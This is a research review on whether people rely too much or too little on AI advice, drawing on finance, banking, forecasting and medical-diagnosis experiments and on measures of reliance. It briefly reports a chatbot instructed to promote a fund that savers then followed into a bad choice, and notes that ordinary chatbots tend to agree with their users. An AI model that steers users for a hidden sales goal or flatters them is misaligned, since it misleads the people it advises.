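The worry that investors neglect automated advice predates chatbots and first concerned robo-advisers, online services that use a customer's answers about things such as age and appetite for risk to build a portfolio, and often manage it too. Önkal and colleagues reported in 2009 that people discount algorithmic advice on investments, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

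*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that robo-advisers can improve people's financial decisions, but people adopted them much more slowly than LLMs. One possible reason is that robo-advisers offer little of the conversation and emotional support that clients value in a human adviser. De Silva told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI is the first new source of financial advice in decades that people have adopted rapidly. Slow adoption of robo-advisers is weak evidence of under-reliance, because someone who never signs up for a service has not rejected any particular advice.

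### Bank customers and a banker's final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks respond to advice they have actually received. In autumn 2021, the researchers approached customers in two branches and invited them to invest in ten personal loans. The loans were real and had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted. For each loan, customers had 100 euros to invest or keep. They decided on all ten, saw advice, and decided again. A lottery would select at least one customer in ten to be paid according to one of their decisions.

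The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans, not an LLM. It estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as income and the purpose of the loan, and had been right about 73% of the time in testing. Before the experiment with customers, 27 of the bank's advisers assessed loans on their own, then again after seeing the AI's risk ratings. Their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, but were about as accurate.

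Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 saw the AI's advice. Another 42 saw a banker's advice, knowing that the banker had worked with the AI and had the final say. The remaining 43 saw the same banker's advice with no mention of AI. Customers considered ten loans, and the AI and the banker each gave correct advice on seven.

For four of the loans, the AI and the banker gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched it 79.2% of the time when it came from the banker using AI, and 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points after adjustment for differences in the advice and between customers. The increase was 21.3 points for the riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9.4 points for the safer ones. Customers who did not know that the banker had used AI followed the advice about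 as often as those who knew.

Customers who saw the banker's advice also earned more, although the advice was no better. This suggests under-reliance, which lower agreement alone would not show. Yang and colleagues put the difference in payoffs at 45%, but they modeled the logarithm of payoffs, which gives great weight to loans that repay almost nothing. The average difference in euros was probably smaller.

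The bank's customers received slightly different descriptions of each adviser, and the advice differed for six loans. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment online in 2024, this time with identical advice and the same statement that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Among the 87 people in the analysis, the banker's involvement again raised agreement, by about 7 points after adjustment.

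Before they knew which adviser they would get, the online participants guessed how accurate each would be. Their average guess was close to 70% for the AI and significantly lower for a banker working alone. So their willingness to follow the banker did not come from a belief that bankers were better at predicting defaults. Emotional trust, or feeling comfortable relying on the adviser, best explained the difference, and it mattered most to people who were unsure of their own decisions. Yang and colleagues warn that if the advice is poor, putting a human in charge could lead customers to over-rely on it.

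### Forecasts from analysts who use AI

Bank customers followed AI advice more when a human was involved, and investors seem to follow analysts' advice less when the analysts use AI. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) tested this effect on investors in four experiments with 3,600 Americans. In the largest, 1,800 people with investment experience estimated how much the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would return over the next year. They then read a forecast of 5% with a sentence of reasoning, and estimated again. Everyone read the same text except for its stated source, which was either analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the bank's analysts using advanced AI tools, or an advanced AI model.

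The average weight of advice was roughly 0.5, and it was significantly lower when the Goldman Sachs analysts had used AI. Participants rated the forecast from the AI model alone as the least credible, but that rating compares an unnamed AI with a famous bank. Comparing the two groups of analysts is fairer because they differed only in whether they used AI.

In a second experiment with 600 people, naming ChatGPT as the source instead of an unspecified AI model did not make the forecast more credible. In a third, 600 people first saw the forecast without a source, and those who then learned that it was from AI found it less credible than before.

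Investors who knew more about AI moved further towards forecasts from analysts who used it, and women moved further towards the AI model's forecast than men did. Yet women rated AI's trustworthiness relative to Goldman Sachs at an average of 3.8 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint. As in medicine, people's stated trust in AI was a poor predictor of how they used its advice.

These experiments show that investors give AI less weight, but not that they give it too little, because nobody reading a forecast of a 5% return could know at the time whether it was a good prediction.

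### Why the results differ

Savers chose a bad fund on a chatbot's advice, but bank customers and investors were hesitant when AI was involved. The studies differ in what people received and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | What people received | Compared with | More influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | Chat about two funds' fees | No advice, or human advisers writing their own messages | Chatbot |
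| Merkle | Investment recommendations | Recommendations from a professional | ChatGPT |
| Yang and colleagues | Recommendation and risk rating for each loan | Similar or identical advice from a banker with AI | Banker with AI |
| Stradi and Verdickt | One forecast with a sentence of reasoning | The same forecast from analysts without AI | Analysts without AI |

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A chatbot's advice can influence many people's decisions compared with no advice, but still influence them less than the same advice from a banker would. On the four loans with identical advice, the savings bank customers' final decisions matched more than two-thirds of the AI's recommendations, so the customers did not ignore it.

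But people also followed the Bayreuth chatbot more than human advisers, so the choice of comparison cannot be the whole explanation. This was probably because the human advisers had to write their own arguments. In the bank and forecast experiments, researchers changed the source of identical or nearly identical advice, and people preferred the human source. When human and AI advisers each supplied their own advice, people followed the AI more. Merkle's participants showed both tendencies. Most chose the professional before seeing any advice, but participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more once they had received them.

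Research by Eric So of MIT and colleagues supports the first half of this explanation. As Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, participants consistently rated human financial advisers as more competent than AI, but were reluctant to tell them about embarrassing problems such as frivolous spending and more willing to tell an AI. A chatbot may therefore receive information that a human adviser does not, which could make its advice better as well as more persuasive.

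The form of the advice probably matters too. A chatbot can work out the fees on the investor's own amount and respond to an objection. But a reader who sees only "5%" and a sentence about economic growth has little except the source to judge the forecast by.

The two kinds of question also differ in how easily people can check the answer. Comparing fees is arithmetic, which people may reasonably expect a computer to get right. Even experts can't be certain whether a borrower will repay or the stock market will rise, and customers most wanted a banker involved when the loans were riskier.

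The AI systems also differed. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, points out that the savings bank's system was built for a single task, whereas investors can now ask a general-purpose LLM any question. The Bayreuth chatbot had instructions to promote a fund, which may make a chatbot more persuasive than usual. Zaino describes other research in which So, Lo and Ross found that a chatbot designed to challenge people's mistaken beliefs about money changed those beliefs substantially. An off-the-shelf LLM had about the same effect as a text box with a prompt for people to reflect on their beliefs. One reason, according to So, is that ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users.

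No experiment has varied the source of the advice, its form and the type of question together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Whether chatbot advice deserves to be followed

Most chatbots have no instructions to sell a particular fund. If their ordinary advice is better than what savers do on their own, ignoring it is the costlier mistake. Early versions of ChatGPT did not reach that standard. Gies College of Business (2026) describes a test with 21 money problems in which an experienced financial planner found basic arithmetic errors and poor judgment about which steps to take first.

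Newer models do much better. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2, changing the details to fit simulated people, and worked out what would happen to someone who followed the advice every year for life. They compared the result with what people actually do and with what economic theory recommends.

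Following the advice would improve most people's finances by the standards of that theory. Nearly everyone would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and would hold less of their wealth in them as they aged past 45. Almost everyone would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while many people of all ages now have very little. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model.

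The advice was worse when circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 advised people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply, even if they had enough savings to avoid it. It advised retired people to spend too little of their wealth, and its advice let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. A saver who rejects these parts of the advice and accepts the rest would be relying on it appropriately.

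The answers also depended on what people asked, much as they did on how patients described their symptoms. In a typical request described in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey's account of the research, the user asks only where to invest $50 at first and $25 a month after that. When the researchers supplied full financial details and asked for lifelong planning, the advice on spending and saving improved. AI recommended lower saving in response to requests from people who had not used it for financial advice before, and following that advice would leave them with about 6% less wealth at 60 than experienced users.

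Women were advised to hold fewer shares than men. About two-thirds of this gap came from differences in what women and men wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers labelled identical requests as coming from a woman or a man. Some of that third may reflect real differences, for example in life expectancy, but a woman who follows the advice cannot tell whether it reflects her circumstances or a bias in the model. The harm can be greater when a chatbot gets an investor's preferences wrong. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), LLM advisers that made this mistake steered people towards unsuitable assets.

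Chatbots tend to give more cautious investment advice than professional advisers do. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports a study in which 190 professionals and nine LLMs chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the LLMs picked safer portfolios, which lowered returns without making wealth much less volatile in the long run. On the most cautious LLM's advice, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, 18% less than the £230,700 estimated for the professionals' average recommendation.

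That comparison leaves out the professionals' fees. With a typical fee of 1% a year, the client of a human adviser would end up with about £190,300, and with any fee above 1.03%, a client following even the most cautious LLM would end up with more. The professionals' recommendations were also an imperfect standard, because some advisers seemed to project their own investment preferences onto their clients. The LLMs varied widely, and some newer models recommended more risk than the humans did. An investor who takes somewhat more risk than a chatbot suggests may therefore be neglecting good advice or correcting for excessive caution, depending on the model and the investor's circumstances.

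## The case that people cannot tell right AI advice from wrong

Doctors, patients and savers have all followed AI advice that was wrong and ignored advice that was right. Some researchers say people make both errors because they are bad at telling right advice from wrong. If so, making people trust AI more or less does little good. Doctors whose hospital persuaded them to trust AI would accept more advice, both right and wrong, and warning them about AI's mistakes would lead them to reject more of both.

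### Discrimination and readiness to follow

Signal detection theory makes this argument precise. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies it to doctors who must decide which patients to refer for suspected cancer. A doctor refers a patient when the apparent need exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold means she refers fewer healthy patients but misses more patients with cancer, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, she has to get better at telling which patients have cancer.

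A person who disagrees with an AI faces a similar choice, because she must decide whether to switch to its answer. Researchers record how often she switches when the AI is right and how often when it is wrong, and calculate two numbers from these shares:

Discrimination (d′) = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Reluctance (c) = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

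The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and about 2 for someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Reluctance is positive for someone who tends to keep their own answer and negative for someone who tends to switch.

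The hypothetical doctor who read 100 scans switched to the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 disagreements in which the AI was right and in 3 of the 12 in which it was wrong. This gives a discrimination of 0.67 and a reluctance of 0.34. The table shows what would happen if one of these numbers changed and the other stayed the same.

| Doctor | Discrimination | Reluctance | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Expected correct answers |
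|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reluctant | 0.67 | 1.00 | 75% | 9% | 74.5 |
| As in the example | 0.67 | 0.34 | 50% | 25% | 78.0 |
| Neutral | 0.67 | 0 | 37% | 37% | 79.5 |
| Very willing | 0.67 | −0.90 | 11% | 71% | 81.1 |
| Better at discriminating | 1.35 | 0.34 | 37% | 16% | 82.0 |

As long as her discrimination stays at 0.67, one error rises whenever the other falls. Only better discrimination reduces both.

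But trading one error for the other can still be worthwhile. The AI is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, so a doctor who is more willing to follow its advice gains more correct answers than she loses. By changing her reluctance alone, she can reach at most about 81 correct answers, compared with 92 if she could always tell right advice from wrong.

### How people respond when the AI disagrees

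*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether people can tell right AI advice from wrong. It reanalyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets are medical, two with dermatologists judging skin lesions and two with endoscopists judging growths found during colonoscopies. In the other six, the participants were mostly online and judged things such as whether a video was fake or whether an offender would be arrested again. None of the datasets concerns finance.

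The AI systems were right 77% of the time and disagreed with people in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates are estimates for four of the datasets, because different people had answered with and without AI.

The same formulas apply to two experiments from earlier sections, Küper and colleagues' with dermatologists and Greubel and colleagues' with savers who used a neutral chatbot.

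| Participants | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper's dermatologists | 10% | 14% | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| People in Berger's ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Greubel's savers (estimated) | 65% | 46% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Neither the dermatologists nor the savers were good at telling right AI advice from wrong. The savers followed it much more readily, which makes them look like a clear case of over-reliance and the dermatologists like one of under-reliance. But the dermatologists accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Urged to trust the AI more, they would have corrected some of their mistakes, but they would probably have given up correct diagnoses at least as readily.

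This comparison is rough because the tasks and the AI systems differed. Difficulty telling right advice from wrong doesn't always mean that people were careless. A dermatologist who sees only the verdict "benign" has little basis for judging whether it is right. The savers had less excuse, because they could have checked the chatbot's advice with arithmetic.

### What warnings achieve

If people have trouble telling right advice from wrong, a warning about AI's mistakes should reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 American crowd workers. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong by design.

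One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had been uncertain about, and for a fourth, they had the model give reasons for an answer without stating the answer.

| Form of the advice | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 29% | 44% |
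| With uncertain words highlighted | 48% | 38% |
| Without a stated answer | 42% | 37% |

As expected, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the answer each reduced over-reliance significantly but increased under-reliance, although the increase was not statistically significant. The disclaimer seems to have reduced both errors, which would mean it helped people tell right advice from wrong. However, this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it did not recur when the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Most participants also initially got the logic questions wrong, and Bo and colleagues counted switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, which the strict measure does not.

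A warning may also fail to change people's behaviour at all. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. They told some participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and gave the others a neutral description. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, the cautioned participants accepted 34.3% of wrong advice and rejected 25.7% of right advice, compared with 34.8% and 26.0% for the others.

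A further analysis by Peters and Scharlau found that cautioned participants gained slightly less from right advice and were not clearly better protected from wrong advice. However, the instruction barely changed how willing people were to follow the AI. These participants were better at telling right advice from wrong than the groups in the earlier table, with a d′ of about 1, so the problem is not equally severe in every task.

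Studies that record only accuracy can miss changes in how readily people decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)* found that people were about equally accurate with different designs of AI support, but they decided on less evidence when the AI recommended an answer. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

### Independent judgments and a tie-breaker

If people are bad at judging AI advice, an organisation could stop asking them to judge it. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI each assess a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person assesses the case independently and breaks the tie. At least one person always supports the final answer, and nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI.

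The researchers simulated the method by combining the AI's answers with answers that people had given without AI. In all ten datasets, the simulated decisions were more accurate than those people made after seeing the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

Datasets with more cases count more toward that average, and more than half of the cases come from the study of rearrests. If each dataset counts equally, the average gain is 3.4 points, and for the four medical datasets it is 2.8 points.

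| Medical dataset | Gain over AI advice | 95% interval | Cases that needed a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 points | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 points | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 2.2 points | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, 11 non-experts | 1.1 points | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |

The main drawback of the tie-breaker method is the extra readings it requires. Across all ten datasets, between 20% and 49% of cases needed a second person. In the medical datasets, each additional correct diagnosis took about 7 to 22 extra readings, which may be worthwhile for cancer but not for a minor complaint. The comparison also favours the tie-breaker method because it uses more human work than giving AI advice to a single doctor. A second opinion might also improve decisions made with AI advice.

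A hospital could limit the cost by having junior doctors read first and senior doctors break ties. When the first reader was among the weakest third of participants, the method beat AI advice by 17 points with a tie-breaker from the strongest third. It did about one point worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker was also among the weakest third.

### Where the method fails

When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than showing people the advice, and about 17 points less accurate than having people work alone. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right.

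These losses arise because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time, without knowing what the AI had answered. *The hybrid confirmation tree (2026)*, an earlier paper by largely the same group, examined this problem mathematically. The method can beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people if the AI is about as accurate as the people, or slightly more accurate, and makes different mistakes from them. It can't beat both if their mistakes overlap heavily.

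In the example of the doctor with 100 scans, she and the AI are both right in 58 cases and disagree in 34. A second doctor who settles 70% of the disagreements correctly would bring the total to about 82 correct answers, more than the AI's 80. But if the second doctor does only as well as the tie-breakers in the ten datasets, who were right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 47% when it was wrong, the total is about 79.

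Some evidence suggests that doctors and AI systems make different enough mistakes that combining their diagnoses improves accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the human and AI errors partly cancelled out.

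The method also needs people who can do the task. In one of the ten datasets, participants identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, so a tie-breaker was barely better than a guess. The AI was right 87% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's answer and were told how accurate the AI was outperformed the tie-breaker method by 6 points.

### Too little reliance in the same data

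Berger and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy partly to people's difficulty telling right AI advice from wrong and partly to their relying on AI too little overall. The second finding supports the researchers who consider under-reliance the more harmful error.

Their averages allow a rough comparison of the two causes. Out of every 100 cases, there were about 21 in which the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and about 13 in which it disagreed and was wrong. The next table shows how many correct answers different ways of settling these disagreements would gain and lose.

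| How disagreements are settled | Gained | Lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people did with AI advice | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Twice the discrimination, same reluctance | 8.9 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| By a tie-breaker | 14.9 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Always in the AI's favour | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| With perfect discrimination | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Always following the AI would have helped more than doubling people's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and about as much as adding a tie-breaker. The tie-breakers were hardly better at making this distinction than the advised participants, with a d′ of about 0.5 compared with 0.4. Most of the method's advantage came from tie-breakers siding with the AI much more often, so its success is weaker evidence for the importance of telling right advice from wrong than it first appears.

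Always telling right advice from wrong, however, would be worth more than twice as much as any of the other options. People who rely on AI too little can recover part of the loss by trusting it more, but to recover the rest they have to learn to recognise its mistakes.

The averages also obscure large differences between tasks. With the fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than people that they could have improved a great deal just by accepting more of its advice. In another dataset, where the task was to judge whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People already showed little bias toward either its answers or their own, so more trust would not have helped them. Their decisions with advice could have matched the accuracy of the tie-breaker method only if they had been much better at telling right advice from wrong.

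The dispute between the two views therefore depends largely on how often the AI is right when it and a person disagree. If it is right in about half of these cases, extra trust adds as many errors as it removes, unless people can tell right advice from wrong. If it is right in most of them, extra trust reduces errors even for people who can't tell the difference. As AI systems improve, they should be right in most disagreements on more tasks. A doctor still needs to recognise the remaining errors, but routinely rejecting the AI's answer will harm her patients more than missing those errors.

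Several of the datasets come from studies in which people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, so the 34% figure could exaggerate how much people under-rely on AI in ordinary work.

### Reviews of many experiments

Reviews of the wider literature agree that people often fail to get the full benefit of AI. The best known, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

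The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis (2026)* cites an example in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. *Confirmation bias (2025)* notes that the overall loss was no longer detectable when Vaccaro and colleagues included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the problem might be fading.

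*AutoAnalysis*, a review that Vaccaro and colleagues published in October 2026, covers 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them absent from their earlier review. It updates itself as new studies appear. AI agents search for the studies and extract the results, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The gap was 0.20 standard deviations after the researchers removed experiments with unusual results.

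These figures cover writing and other creative work as well as decisions, but exclude the image classifiers that radiologists use. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with LLMs did not consistently outperform the LLMs alone, and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

None of these reviews can show whether trouble telling right advice from wrong or too little reliance is the bigger problem, because they compare final performance. People who reject almost all advice from an AI that outperforms them will do worse than the AI, and so will people who accept its advice more often but at random. To distinguish the two problems, researchers have to report responses to right and wrong advice separately, as Berger and colleagues did.

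## Whether following wrong advice is always a mistake

Researchers disagree about whether people rely on AI too much or too little partly because they apply different standards. Some count how often doctors accepted wrong advice, and so judge each decision by how it turned out. Agarwal and colleagues instead compared the weight radiologists gave the AI's predictions with the weight those predictions deserved. A doctor who gives the predictions the right weight can still do badly by the first standard, because some of the advice they reasonably accept will turn out to be wrong.

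### Judging the outcome or the policy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes "outcome-graded" from "strategy-graded" reliance. By the outcome-graded standard, following advice is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. By the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person could know at the time.

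Suppose a loan officer is right in 75% of cases on her own, an AI is right in 90%, and she cannot tell when it is wrong. The table shows how she would do if she switched to the AI's answer in some share of their disagreements, chosen at random.

| Disagreements in which she switches | Strict over-reliance | Strict under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 87% |
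| Half | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 75% |

If a user's best policy is to follow the AI every time, doing so gives her the worst possible score for over-reliance. She will get fewer decisions right if she tries to improve that score.

Fok and Weld prefer the policy standard for two reasons. Nobody can apply the outcome standard until the result is known, so it cannot guide a decision. It can also lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. If two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but only one does, then under the outcome standard following the AI was right for one application and a mistake for the other.

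A perfect score by the outcome standard does not guarantee good decisions either. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right in only 10% of cases, but the two people it advises can always tell when it is right, so they accept all of its right advice and reject all of its wrong advice. Alone, one of them is right in 80% of cases and the other in 50%. With the AI's advice, they are right in 82% and 55%.

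The policy standard is also hard to apply because it requires deciding what a person could have known. An AI's past record may justify following its advice in general, but not in a case where there are signs that the advice may be wrong. Fok and Weld compare this to a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.

Researchers sometimes control what participants know. Vinas and colleagues did not tell their physicians how reliable the AI's labels were, and they think the physicians probably assumed that the AI was validated and free of errors. If so, following the labels was sensible at first but became harder to defend as the outcomes of 60 patients came in.

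Unlike Fok and Weld, Raees and Papangelis regard always following an accurate system as compliance, not appropriate reliance. This makes sense if the person's job is to catch the AI's errors. The loan officer who always follows the AI makes the best decisions she can, but she doesn't protect a bank that employs her as a safeguard. The outcome standard is therefore better for testing human oversight, while the policy standard better shows whether someone is using advice sensibly.

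### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the policy standard into a measure. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI, and compare it with that of a perfect reasoner who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. In their terms, a person over-relies if her level is higher than the perfect reasoner's and under-relies if it is lower, so accepting a single piece of wrong advice does not by itself count as either.

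The example of the doctor with 100 scans shows how the method works. Working alone, she was right on 70 and the AI on 80. They disagreed on 34, and the AI was right on 22 of these. Suppose that scan quality is the only clue to the AI's errors, and that the AI was right on 17 of the 20 sharp scans they disagreed on but only 5 of the 14 blurred ones. A perfect reasoner would follow the AI on the sharp scans and the doctor on the blurred ones.

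| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always following whichever is better alone, here the AI | 80 |
| Benchmark: the perfect reasoner | 84 |
| The best expected score with only 14 switches, the number the doctor made | 79.8 |
| The doctor's actual score | 78 |

The doctor falls 6 answers short of the benchmark. She switched in 14 disagreements when she should have switched in 20, and even the best choice of 14 would have left her 4.2 answers short. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss. The other 1.8 answers are the discrimination loss, which arises because she did not switch in the best 14 cases. To make studies comparable, they divide each loss by the difference between benchmark and baseline, the most that combining person and AI could add:

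Reliance loss = (84 − 79.8) ÷ (84 − 80) = 1.05

Discrimination loss = (79.8 − 78) ÷ (84 − 80) = 0.45

The two add up to more than 1 because the doctor did worse than the baseline. Most of her loss comes from following the AI too rarely, so encouraging her to trust it more would help.

The perfect reasoner also accepts wrong advice on 3 of the 12 scans where only the doctor was right, because those 3 scans are sharp and show no sign that the advice is wrong. Its strict over-reliance rate is therefore 25%, the same as the doctor's. Judged by outcomes alone, the perfect reasoner looks no better than the doctor at resisting wrong advice, even though it made the best possible use of the evidence and the doctor did not.

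Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments with online participants. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered LSAT questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance kept explanations from helping. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than a perfect reasoner would, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, so telling these people to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem.

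The reanalysis of a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, found that even a perfect reasoner would barely have beaten the AI alone. People had so little to add that the experiment was a poor test of whether they could work well with an AI. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

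The method's accuracy depends on how well it estimates what a perfect reasoner could know. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed that a perfect reasoner could have learned to predict the outcomes in the data. This amounts to hindsight, and they describe the resulting benchmark as an upper limit. In the example of the 100 scans, this assumption would raise the benchmark from 84 to 92 and the discrimination loss from 1.8 answers to 6. A more cautious estimate, which grouped similar cases, supported the same conclusions. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that an intervention aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

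### The dispute over the physicians' trial

The choice of standard affects how to interpret the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians who had been trained in AI made less accurate diagnoses when GPT-4o's recommendations contained planted errors. They attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect resembles that of any inaccurate information. A doctor will also go wrong if a laboratory sends her another patient's results, even if she has no bias towards laboratories.

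Both sides can accept the trial's figures, because they disagree about the cause. The trial cannot identify the cause, because it did not record the physicians' opinions before they saw the advice, and none of them received the same advice from a human. NEJM Clinician describes the planted errors as clinically significant, but that does not mean they were easy to spot.

An experiment could settle the question by giving two groups of physicians identically worded wrong recommendations and telling one group that they came from an AI and the other that they came from a colleague. If the AI group did worse, the physicians were deferring to the AI because it was an AI. If both groups did equally badly, Zwaan and colleagues would be right about the cause. A third group without advice would show how much harm the recommendations did. Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4 had a group without AI, but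 no planted errors.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared AI with a colleague as the source of advice on chest X-rays. This is probably the experiment with relabelled advice that Sánchez describes. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each participant saw eight cases with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

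Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not stop wrong advice from lowering their accuracy. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Among the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%.

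These results favour Zwaan and colleagues, but the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a small one. The advice was also a short diagnosis, and an LLM's fluent reasoning might persuade doctors when a short diagnosis would not. A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), gave only correct advice. Physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI, so the source can sometimes matter.

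Under the policy standard, some of the physicians who accepted the wrong advice may not have made a mistake. The adviser was right in six cases out of eight. A physician who would get fewer than six right alone, and cannot recognise the adviser's errors, would do best to follow the advice every time. Gaube and colleagues would classify that physician as "susceptible". Their study had no group without advice, so nobody knows how many participants fit this description.

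Even if Zwaan and colleagues are right, wrong advice harms patients just as much whether a doctor gets it from an AI or a colleague. But the remedy may differ, because training doctors to be wary of machines would not address the problem if people mislead them just as easily.

### When a chatbot that is often wrong still helps

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

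Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

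People without access to the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include questions on which they chose not to consult it. People with access also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without.

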